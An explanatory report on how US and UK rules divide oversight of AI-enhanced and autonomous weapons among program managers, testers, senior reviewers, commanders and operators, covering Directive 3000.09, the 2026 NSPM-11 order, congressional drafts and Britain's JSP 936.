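# Human oversight and the chain of command in military AI: who tests, fields and manages AI-enhanced weapons

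## The people and decisions between a weapon's design and its use

An AI-enhanced weapon uses software trained on data to do some of the work that soldiers used to do themselves, such as steering toward a target, recognizing a vehicle or choosing what to hit. Engineers build the weapon, testers try it out, officials approve it, commanders order its use and service members operate it. Human oversight is the general name for these people's powers to approve a weapon or an AI system before its use, supervise or stop it during use, and review what it did afterward. How a country divides those powers affects whether its troops trust the weapon and who is accountable when it hits the wrong target.

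Military oversight runs along the chain of command, the line of authority through which orders pass down and accountability passes up. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI in US national security, describes it as a designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control toward a lawful objective. For American combat operations, it runs from the president through the secretary of defense to a combatant commander (the general or admiral in charge of a region or a function) and down to individual soldiers. In a second line of authority, the Army, Navy and other services buy and test weapons and train people to use them, and the combatant commanders then direct the fighting. So most of the people who know how a weapon behaved in testing are outside the line of officers who will order its use.

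Those officers work under rules of engagement, which are orders that set when, where, against whom and with how much force troops may fight. The rules can be stricter than the law of war. For example, the law may allow a strike on an ammunition truck in a village, but the rules that month may require a general to approve any strike there.

A course guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, divides targeting into six phases: setting the commander's objectives, developing and ranking targets, working out which weapons suit them, the commander's decision, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Targets that turn up during an operation go through a faster sequence within the fifth phase. The joint doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) and a U.S. Army targeting manual list its steps as find (spot a possible target), fix (pin down what and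 where it is), track (keep it in view), target (pick a weapon and get permission), engage (strike) and assess (check the damage). Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Identification belongs in the fix step, according to a comment by Italy that NATO (2016) printed with its targeting doctrine. Image-recognition software also has most to offer at that step. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, from documents seen by Bloomberg, that in April 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in designating targets.

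### One munition from program office to strike

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. A hypothetical US Army version carries a camera and software that recognizes air-defense radars, and it has two modes. In the first, the operator marks a target on a screen and the munition attacks it. In the second, the munition searches an area the commander has set and attacks whatever it recognizes as a radar.

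The first of these people is the program manager, who runs the contract, budget and schedule and makes many decisions that nobody can change later. If the manager buys a munition whose radio link fails under jamming, no operator will be able to call it back once the jamming starts, whatever the manuals require. The offices above the program manager are changing. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach its initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

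The second mode lets the munition choose its own targets, so a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Fielding means issuing the weapon to units for real use, with the training, maintenance and software support it needs. Between the two approvals, engineers check whether the munition meets its specification, and then ordinary soldiers try it in conditions meant to resemble combat, a stage called operational testing. A legal adviser also reviews whether forces could ever use the weapon lawfully.

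The munition then reaches a brigade. The unit commander learns that enemy radars have moved into a valley and decides to send the munition there. The commander picks the mode, draws the search area and sets how long the munition may stay in it. Another legal adviser, on the commander's staff, advises for this strike on whether the radars are lawful targets, how many civilians live nearby and what the rules of engagement permit. The operator then launches the munition.

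In the first mode, the operator then watches the video, confirms that the object on the screen is a radar, and orders the attack. In the second, the software finds, fixes, tracks and engages the target, and the last human decision may be to launch the weapon. The commander then has to rely on the choice of valley and time limit, instead of an operator's visual check, to prevent an attack on the wrong object.

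"The operator" is often several people. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike needs a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Hitting one target with one small drone therefore takes three to six people.

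Finally, suppose the munition hits a farm truck. An investigator collects the video, software logs and orders, and works backward from the strike. Perhaps the software misidentified the truck's load as an antenna, and the testers had never tested it on a loaded truck. Perhaps the commander drew the area too wide, or the operator saw the truck and had two seconds to react. Each finding points to a different person on the path from design to use.

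### Classes of autonomy

The munition is a semi-autonomous weapon in the first mode and an autonomous one in the second, as defined in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current title of Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so this section uses the 2023 wording.

An autonomous weapon system can, once someone has activated it, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon that lets a person stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system differs from both because it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still search for, track and identify targets, suggest priorities, time the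 shot and home in on the target.

A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a less clear case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the directive's wording does not settle whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

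Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on what a military allows as well as on what the machine can do. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission with an operator supervising. Yet Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, notes that the operator still made the final decision on each target. A weapon that could be autonomous was operating as a semi-autonomous one, and an order or a software setting could presumably reverse that. The capability is old. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy could already find and destroy radar emitters on its own, and it arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

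Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a person. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, is the best-known American example. Such software fires nothing, and the directive covers only weapon systems. Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them, because they argue that this software does the selecting, wherever the explosive is. Their argument is strongest for software that acts without a person's approval, which they expect soon. For now, the official American position still matches the distinction that retired Air Force Lt. Gen. David Deptula draws in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction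 does not address how carefully the person checks what the software proposes.

Journalists and academics more often describe a human as "in the loop" (a person must act before each attack), "on the loop" (a person watches and can stop an attack) or "out of the loop" (a person does neither). These phrases only roughly match the American classes.

| Class | Who selects the target | Nearest loop phrase | Where the match fails |
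|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | In the loop | After launch, a homing missile may be beyond anyone's recall |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Software, while a person can intervene | On the loop | Attacks may come faster than a person can follow |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | Software | Out of the loop | A commander still chose the mission, the place and the time |
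| Decision-support system | A person, helped by software | In the loop | The person may approve a recommendation without really checking it |

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop phrases like "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he is defending a policy he helped make, but he is right that the directive doesn't contain that phrase. His main objection is that such phrases suggest continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but switches it to automatic when more missiles come in than a person can track, and it then fires by itself. Horowitz finds human judgment in both the command decision to use the gun to protect the ship and the operator's decision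 to switch modes.

### Judgment and control

The US Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The department has not defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

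Many other governments and campaign groups prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which also has no agreed definition, though people generally take it to require closer human involvement. According to Horowitz, the United States has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision weapons would not meet. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, found that the 2023 directive repeated shortcomings of the 2012 version. The group also noted that the Pentagon had removed the word "human" before "operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the edit changed less than it might seem.

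The two standards could judge the imagined munition differently. If a commander sent it into an empty valley for forty minutes in its second mode, it could meet the American standard, provided that testing supported the commander's confidence and the limits were tight. It would fail a demanding reading of meaningful human control unless somebody could see the radar and call off the dive. The disagreement is over how much weight to give a decision made before launch once the scene below has changed. That decision may deserve a lot of weight in a desert or on the open sea. Horowitz concedes that an autonomous tank would probably need much closer oversight, because it would meet far more varied targets and surroundings.

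### Trust and responsibility

Trust, as surveys measure it, is a soldier's belief that the munition will do what it should, while reliance is how the soldier acts when the munition marks something as a radar. Reliance often doesn't match trust. A sailor with ten missiles coming in may switch the Phalanx to automatic despite serious doubts about it, because leaving it in manual would be worse. A drone operator may think highly of the software and still check every target by eye because the rules of engagement require it.

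Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Suppose the munition's software identifies radars correctly 95 times in 100 in open desert and 70 times in 100 in a town. An operator whose trust is calibrated has confidence in the software in the desert and doubts it in the town. One who accepts every identification in both places relies on it about the right amount in the desert but far too much in the town. Psychologists call the error in the town automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the machine's advice when it is right. More trust is therefore an improvement only where there was too little before. Horowitz expects the Pentagon's review process to raise trust among the troops who use autonomous weapons. That may well happen,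 but it would not show whether they trust the weapons to the right degree.

"Responsibility" also has several meanings. It can mean having a duty, such as a tester's duty to test realistically; being legally liable, so that a court may punish someone or order them to pay compensation; or deserving blame. In the farm truck example, suppose the commander chose an empty valley on good intelligence and the truck drove in a minute before the strike. The commander must still explain the strike to superiors, because ordering it was the commander's decision, but probably faces no conviction and deserves little blame. A program manager who cut the tests short to meet a deadline might deserve much blame without having broken any criminal law.

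Horowitz writes that the commander who sends out an autonomous aircraft would be "accountable and responsible" for the force it uses. This claim is most secure if it refers to the commander's duty. Legal liability depends on doctrines such as command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Some philosophers argue that a machine can cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed, which they call a responsibility gap.

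### What the evidence can show

Written rules show who is supposed to act, but it is harder to learn whether anyone did. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon. Memos, budgets and other organizational records are more informative about who holds which job and how much money they have, though many of these records describe plans, such as the October 2027 date for the new command.

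Tests measure how a weapon performs in conditions the testers thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Accident investigations give the most detailed account of what crews saw and did, but they cover only failures and seldom show how often the same weapon worked. Reporting from wars covers real use, but it often relies on people with something to gain from their version. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked on their own in Libya, which the manufacturer disputes.

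Surveys measure what service members believe about weapons that many of them have never handled. This is trust in the first sense, and it tells us little about reliance. Experiments measure reliance, and researchers can identify causes by changing one thing at a time. But the subjects are usually at a screen and in no danger, so the size of an effect may be quite different in combat. Legal and moral arguments address who should answer for a strike, but court and disciplinary records are needed to find out how often anyone does.

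## What US rules assign to testers, officials, commanders and operators

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the January 2023 version. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's news service, reported that the core of the policy had stayed the same, and that new technology, a reorganized department and a changed security environment had prompted the revision.

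The Pentagon can rewrite an order like this without congressional approval. In 2026, the White House demanded a new version, and senators tried to write parts of the old one into law.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can pick targets automatically. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or anything that is not a weapon, including targeting software such as Maven.

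| Who | Duties before a weapon reaches units | Duties afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The services, Special Operations Command and defense agencies | Design and test the weapon, arrange its legal review, write tactics and training, submit it for senior review if it needs one | Watch for changes that call for new tests, keep training current |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Oversees developmental testing, takes part in the review before development | Helps the services spot changes that need new tests |
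| Director of operational test and evaluation | Sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for the largest programs | Sets standards for collecting data on weapons in use |
| Chief digital and AI officer | Issues guidance on testing AI | Monitors the AI in weapons and advises the secretary |
| General counsel | Coordinates the legal review of weapons that go to senior review | Gives guidance on significant legal issues |
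| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Assesses whether the forces need the weapon | Publishes doctrine for using it |
| Combatant commanders | Identify operational needs | Use the weapon only as its designers, testers and approvers intended |

Nobody in the table has the job of investigating a mistaken strike; other Pentagon rules cover those investigations. An investigator could use the directive to identify which duties people had neglected, but the directive does not name one person who must answer for the result.

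### What designers must build in

Several narrower design requirements give some content to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. For example, a loitering munition given forty minutes to search one valley may not go on to the next without more input when its time runs out. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it cannot get that input and has to break off. The program manager therefore has to decide, long before any battle, whether a munition that breaks off crashes in an empty field, disarms itself or flies home.

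Such limits control where and when a weapon attacks. They would not have saved the farm truck, which drove into the area before the time limit expired.

The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand. They should show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, report the system's status, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. Switching off a search mode before launch is easier than recalling a munition in flight, and the directive does not require every weapon to allow a recall. Only weapons classed as operator-supervised must allow an operator to stop attacks.

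The Department of Defense also wants the relevant personnel to be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and data sources to an "appropriate" degree. This is hard to achieve with image-recognition software, because engineers often cannot say why a trained network mistook one object for another.

### What testing must show

Engineers first verify and validate a weapon by checking that its hardware and software meet the specification and do the intended job. Engineers also run developmental tests, which are followed by operational tests. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

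Some of the requirements suit software that learns from data. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which may appear only when a system's parts work together in new conditions. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data. After the initial operational tests, the services must test later changes to make sure that none has weakened a critical safety feature. If an update lets the munition circle back after it loses track of a radar, for example, the Pentagon's test office can order separate tests of that behavior or new tests of the whole weapon.

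The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong targets, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Its glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Minimizing failures means reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A flexible threshold makes sense, because errors that are tolerable in a munition used at sea would be disastrous in a town. But the brigade commander therefore cannot infer a munition's error rate from the fact that it passed. The commander needs the test report, which the directive does not explicitly require anyone to send to the brigade.

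The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as well as software errors, jamming and decoys. If an operator misreads a confusing screen and hits the truck, that is a failure just as a coding mistake would be. This definition is useful to engineers, since a better screen may prevent the next accident. It is less helpful for deciding who deserves blame, because the same word covers the designer's mistake and the operator's.

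### Who sits on the senior review

Most autonomous weapons need unanimous approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintenance, before fielding. The vice chairman is the only military officer among them and does not command forces in the field.

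Formal development starts fairly late. For the largest programs it begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing a technology to engineering a product, and for other programs it follows the preliminary design review. A company can therefore build and fly prototypes before the officials see anything. The definition of fielding is strict, however, and includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so a brigade could not take an unapproved munition to war as an experiment.

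Before development, the officials mainly examine designs and plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and keeps attacks within the intended limits, and that target selection accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need a demonstration that the controls, training and tactics allow human judgment, and tests showing that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A system must also be in place to monitor changes in the surroundings, the data or the way troops use the weapon. The later review is better informed, but refusing approval is presumably easier before development, when the Pentagon has not yet paid for a finished weapon.

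A working group supports the officials. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from four parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or active-duty service members, which excludes suppliers. The services and the combatant commands are not represented either, so the people who will operate the weapon can influence the review only through evidence others collect from them.

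### Two weapons on the flowchart

The Department of Defense provides a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review. A weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process instead if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or do its makers intend it only for semi-autonomous use?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends crewed vehicles, ships or bases against equipment in a sudden or overwhelming attack?
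- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels against equipment?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

Suppose the Navy wants a new destroyer gun that, like the Phalanx, can fire by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. No earlier approval covers the gun, and its automatic mode means it is not purely semi-autonomous. But it qualifies for the ship-defense exemption, and so needs no senior review, because a person supervises it, its targets are missiles, the ship has a crew and the attack leaves only seconds to respond. Engineers must still test the gun, and lawyers must still review it. The Navy should also record why the exemption applies, once before development and again before fielding.

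The exemption covers only attacks on "materiel", the military word for equipment, so it would no longer apply if the Navy wanted the gun to pick out individual people on a nearby boat and fire at them by itself. This limit protects people less than it appears to, because a crewed aircraft presumably counts as equipment too.

The loitering munition takes the other route because its search mode makes it an autonomous weapon, and the directive expressly includes weapons that also have a semi-autonomous mode. The defensive exemptions do not apply because the Army uses it to attack, and the non-lethal exemption does not apply because it explodes. Unless an earlier approval covers it, all three officials must approve the munition before formal development. They would probably focus mainly on the size of the search area and on objects that resemble radars. If they approve, the Army develops and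 tests the munition, then submits it for a second review before fielding. If they refuse at either stage, the project stops.

The Army could avoid these requirements by fielding the munition with only the mode in which an operator marks the target. The classification depends on intended use, so the service buying the weapon has a lot of discretion. It can ask the working group whether a weapon needs senior review, but the directive does not require it to.

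Some later changes to an approved weapon require new approval. If the Army later wanted the munition to attack tanks, the new target set would probably require two more senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding. New algorithms, missions, surroundings or enemy countermeasures can also require new reviews if they "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". The omission hardly matters for a missile whose design stays fixed for ten years, but when engineers retrain software every few weeks, someone has to keep deciding whether the latest version is still the weapon that the officials approved.

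### Waivers and secrecy

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any reviewing official may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for waivers. The other duties still apply, so the munition would need testing, a legal review and trained operators. Breaking Defense notes that the 2012 version also contained a waiver.

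Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, listed in AGORA's catalog of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The provision also amends a 2025 law to include legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

It is hard to find out whether officials have ever used the review. In 2023 the Pentagon refused to discuss particular weapons with DefenseScoop. According to Breaking Defense, Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the Pentagon had given campaigners the same answer that January when they asked about the history of the process. The outlet contrasted this with a much clearer official statement in 2019. Secrecy about a weapon's weak points is reasonable, but a count of approvals and refusals would reveal little to an enemy. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell whether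 the review has ever blocked a weapon, and soldiers may have no way to learn whether it covered a munition they are issued.

### What commanders and operators must do

Everyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This requirement applies to the brigade commander who draws the search area and the soldier who launches the munition.

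Combatant commanders must also keep the use of a weapon consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. If a use or modification would require senior approval, they must get that approval before allowing it. For example, if the Army had fielded the munition without its search mode and a technician at the front found a way to switch it on, the commander would have to forbid its use or refer the question to Washington, even if losing a battle created strong pressure to use it.

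The Department of Defense requires the services to certify that operators are trained in what a system can do and how to use it lawfully. Training and doctrine must also help operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. In effect, this requires calibrated trust. The munition's operator, for example, should know that it performs worse in towns than in open desert. But the directive sets no minimum hours of training and no test of understanding, so a service could certify an operator who has completed the course but still trusts every label on the screen.

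The directive repeats a principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which requires its personnel to use judgment and care "while remaining responsible" for the development, deployment and use of AI. This rules out blaming the machine, but it does not divide responsibility between a hurried tester and the commander who relied on the test.

### Why the directive bans no weapon and needs no human in the loop

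The directive sets a procedure for approving weapons and does not ban any type of weapon. A drone that searched for individual soldiers and killed them without an operator selecting them would fit none of the exemptions, so it would need senior review. The three officials could then approve it if they found that it met the criteria. The services may support only weapons that the law allows, but those legal limits would apply even without the directive.

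The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, since it exists partly to let the Pentagon buy weapons that choose their own targets. The criteria for the pre-development review refer to human judgment in the weapon's "planning and employment processes". A commander can therefore exercise that judgment when choosing where to send a munition, minutes or hours before it finds a radar to attack.

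The directive does not require a human in the loop, but in June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that it always keeps one there. The official may have been describing how American forces currently operate, but that practice could change without any change to the directive. A service member who heard the statement might wrongly think the directive guarantees this safeguard.

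Human Rights Watch has long complained that the American standard for human judgment is vague. Officials reply that the right level of judgment depends on context, which is a good answer to anyone who wants one rule for everything. But a standard can depend on context and still be specific. Rules of engagement change from place to place and month to month, yet they can specify exactly who must approve a strike. The Pentagon could similarly require, for example, a live video link for attacks in towns but not for attacks on the open sea. Senior reviewers may already attach such conditions to particular weapons. If so, the standard is less vague to insiders than to outsiders, and part of Human Rights Watch's complaint is really about secrecy. At least the soldiers who use the weapons need to know the conditions.

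### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026, or until September 3, to update the directive. The White House also ordered yearly reviews, which CSIS calls the directive's first fixed revision cycle. More than ten years separated the 2012 and 2023 versions. Yearly reviews suit fast-changing software, but they also give each administration more chances to loosen the rules and give units more versions to learn.

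The memorandum requires the update to support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit a wider policy of speeding up adoption and removing unnecessary barriers. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. That definition seems to cover both a person who stops the munition in mid-dive and an engineer who fixes the software a week after the munition hit the truck.

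The memorandum also bars suppliers from having the power to disable an AI system that troops depend on, so any such power would belong to the government. The clause appeared during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for specific obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The clause does not mention mistaken strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations gave a broader reading when it introduced *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz. It described the memorandum as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The memorandum's opening supports this reading, since it attributes public trust in the military to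 "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". The commander who sent the munition into the valley was already accountable for that decision under ordinary military authority, and the memorandum leaves that largely unchanged.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed rewrite of the directive. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Senator Gallego's office (2026) listed some of his questions, including how the directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons. He also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident so that a host country would close American bases. Arguments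 about speed tend to miss the letter's point that American troops would be near these weapons when they failed, so weaker testing might reduce the trust the Pentagon needs for faster adoption.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update, because no public report of its release had come to light by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In 2023 the Pentagon published a news story about the revised directive on the day it took effect, so the lack of a report this time suggests that the update is late or that officials have kept it private. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, which could contain some new rules for weapons.

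### What Congress may put into law

The Institute for Law & AI observes that Congress makes much of its AI policy through the annual defense authorization act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. Most of the rules follow a bill by Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

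The committee also used substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Kelly aims to keep human authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the provisions, several of which go beyond the directive.

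| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Necessary only for weapons that rely on a defensive exemption | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them |
| Intervention | Clear procedures for switching functions off; a means of stopping attacks only for operator-supervised weapons | Systems must have a means to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that allow manual control |
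| Target selection | Technology that personnel can audit, with no express duty to log each selection | Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | Services monitor their own weapons and collect data | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No provision | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one |

The supervision and intervention rules could affect the munition's search mode most. The effect would depend largely on whether a radio link that fails under jamming counts as a means of intervention. If it does, the Army could meet the rule with the munition it already has. Otherwise, an unsupervised search behind enemy lines might become unlawful, a much bigger change than one would expect from the committee's generally favorable view of autonomous weapons.

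The records and the repository would probably help investigators more than any other part of the draft. If a record showed why the software mistook the truck for a radar, an investigator could tell whether the cause was a gap in the training data or a commander's bad choice of area. The repository could show that four other units had reported similar errors. It would also collect reports of near misses, which leave no wreckage and which units might otherwise forget.

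The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch or detonate. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left that out. AI could therefore still help draw up the list of targets from which a president chooses.

The draft would also turn the existing senior review into law, so that no secretary could abolish it by signing a new directive. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would forbid lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee kept that phrase, which critics find vague. The new wording about "ultimate human responsibility" adds little by itself, because a commander can bear full responsibility for a munition and have no way to stop it. Only the practical requirements in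 the draft would change that.

The House Armed Services Committee told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gave fewer details and deferred more to the department, the Arms Control Association reports. In late October, with the outcome still open, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for strong safeguards in the final bill.

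On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text, which it said came from its own June bill and the version the House passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber released a version that day.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading under procurement or research mentions the Senate committee's rules on supervision, intervention, target records, incidents or nuclear launch. One heading mentions a "test and evaluation repository", but the repository belongs to the center that manages the Pentagon's test ranges and is not obviously a place to report accidents.

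It is unclear whether any of the Senate committee's five provisions survived the negotiations. The headings do not show this, because Congress has put similar rules elsewhere before. The provision on waivers, section 1061 of the 2026 act, amended section 1066 of the 2025 act, and both sections are in the tenth title, well after procurement and research. Unless Congress enacts the committee's provisions, most of the duties of testers, officials, commanders and operators will continue to depend on a directive that the Pentagon can change by itself.

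## What other countries' rules and international texts assign

American policy reserves its strictest approval process for autonomous weapons. Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, covers nearly all the AI its armed forces use, from software that recognizes tanks to language models in personnel offices. It therefore applies to the kind of targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

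The ministry bases JSP 936 on "meaningful human control", the phrase that the United States opposes, but this does not necessarily make British troops supervise their weapons more closely. Under the policy, people achieve this control through "context-appropriate human involvement" across a system's life, which can include limits on where it operates, when it operates or which functions it performs. The ministry also accepts that an autonomous system may choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The imagined loitering munition could probably search its valley under British policy too, if the commander set tight limits and the tests were good.

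### Britain's approval levels

Each use of AI must have an ethical risk rating that combines the severity and likelihood of harm. Minor and moderate risks stay with the organization running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate them further. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, for example the committee that approves investments. Projects with severe or critical risks need approval from the second permanent under secretary, a very senior civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. Weapons merit "special attention", but the policy does not require approval at this most senior level for every weapon.

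In the United States, the munition needs senior review because of its search mode. In Britain, the level of approval would depend on the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended. For example, the project team might first rate the munition as a severe risk because it might hit civilians, then add a rule against using it near towns and lower the rating to moderate. The Army could then approve the munition itself. If a brigade later ignored the rule, its troops would be using a weapon with a severe risk that no senior official had accepted.

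The British approach covers dangerous software even if it fires nothing. A program that ranks hundreds of targets a day could need approval at the top of the ministry. But the process depends heavily on whoever calculates the rating, much as the American process depends on how a service classifies its own weapon. The ministry issued JSP 936 with only preliminary guidance on these ratings and left the full method to a second volume.

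### Britain's accountable officers

Every major organization in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that each AI project has proper ethical checks and creates the roles needed to carry them out. The organization's executive board must also send the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

When a system moves from its developers to its users, the officer on the developers' side must ensure that the receiving organization has arrangements for accountability, and the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Operators must also learn what conditions the system was designed for. A British brigade should therefore learn that its munition works worse in towns, whereas an American brigade might have to ask for the test report to find out.

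JSP 936 is unusually explicit that responsibility extends beyond the operator. It requires the organizations that govern a project to identify who is responsible for each factor in the outcome, including the correctness of the training data. For every agreed use, they must also record where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. An investigator of the farm truck strike could start with both the commander who drew the search area and the person responsible for a set of training images that contained no loaded trucks.

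After a weapon enters service, units must monitor the software's performance and the surroundings in which they use it. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. If troops want to use the system in a new setting, the ministry requires a fresh check of how people control it and who answers for it.

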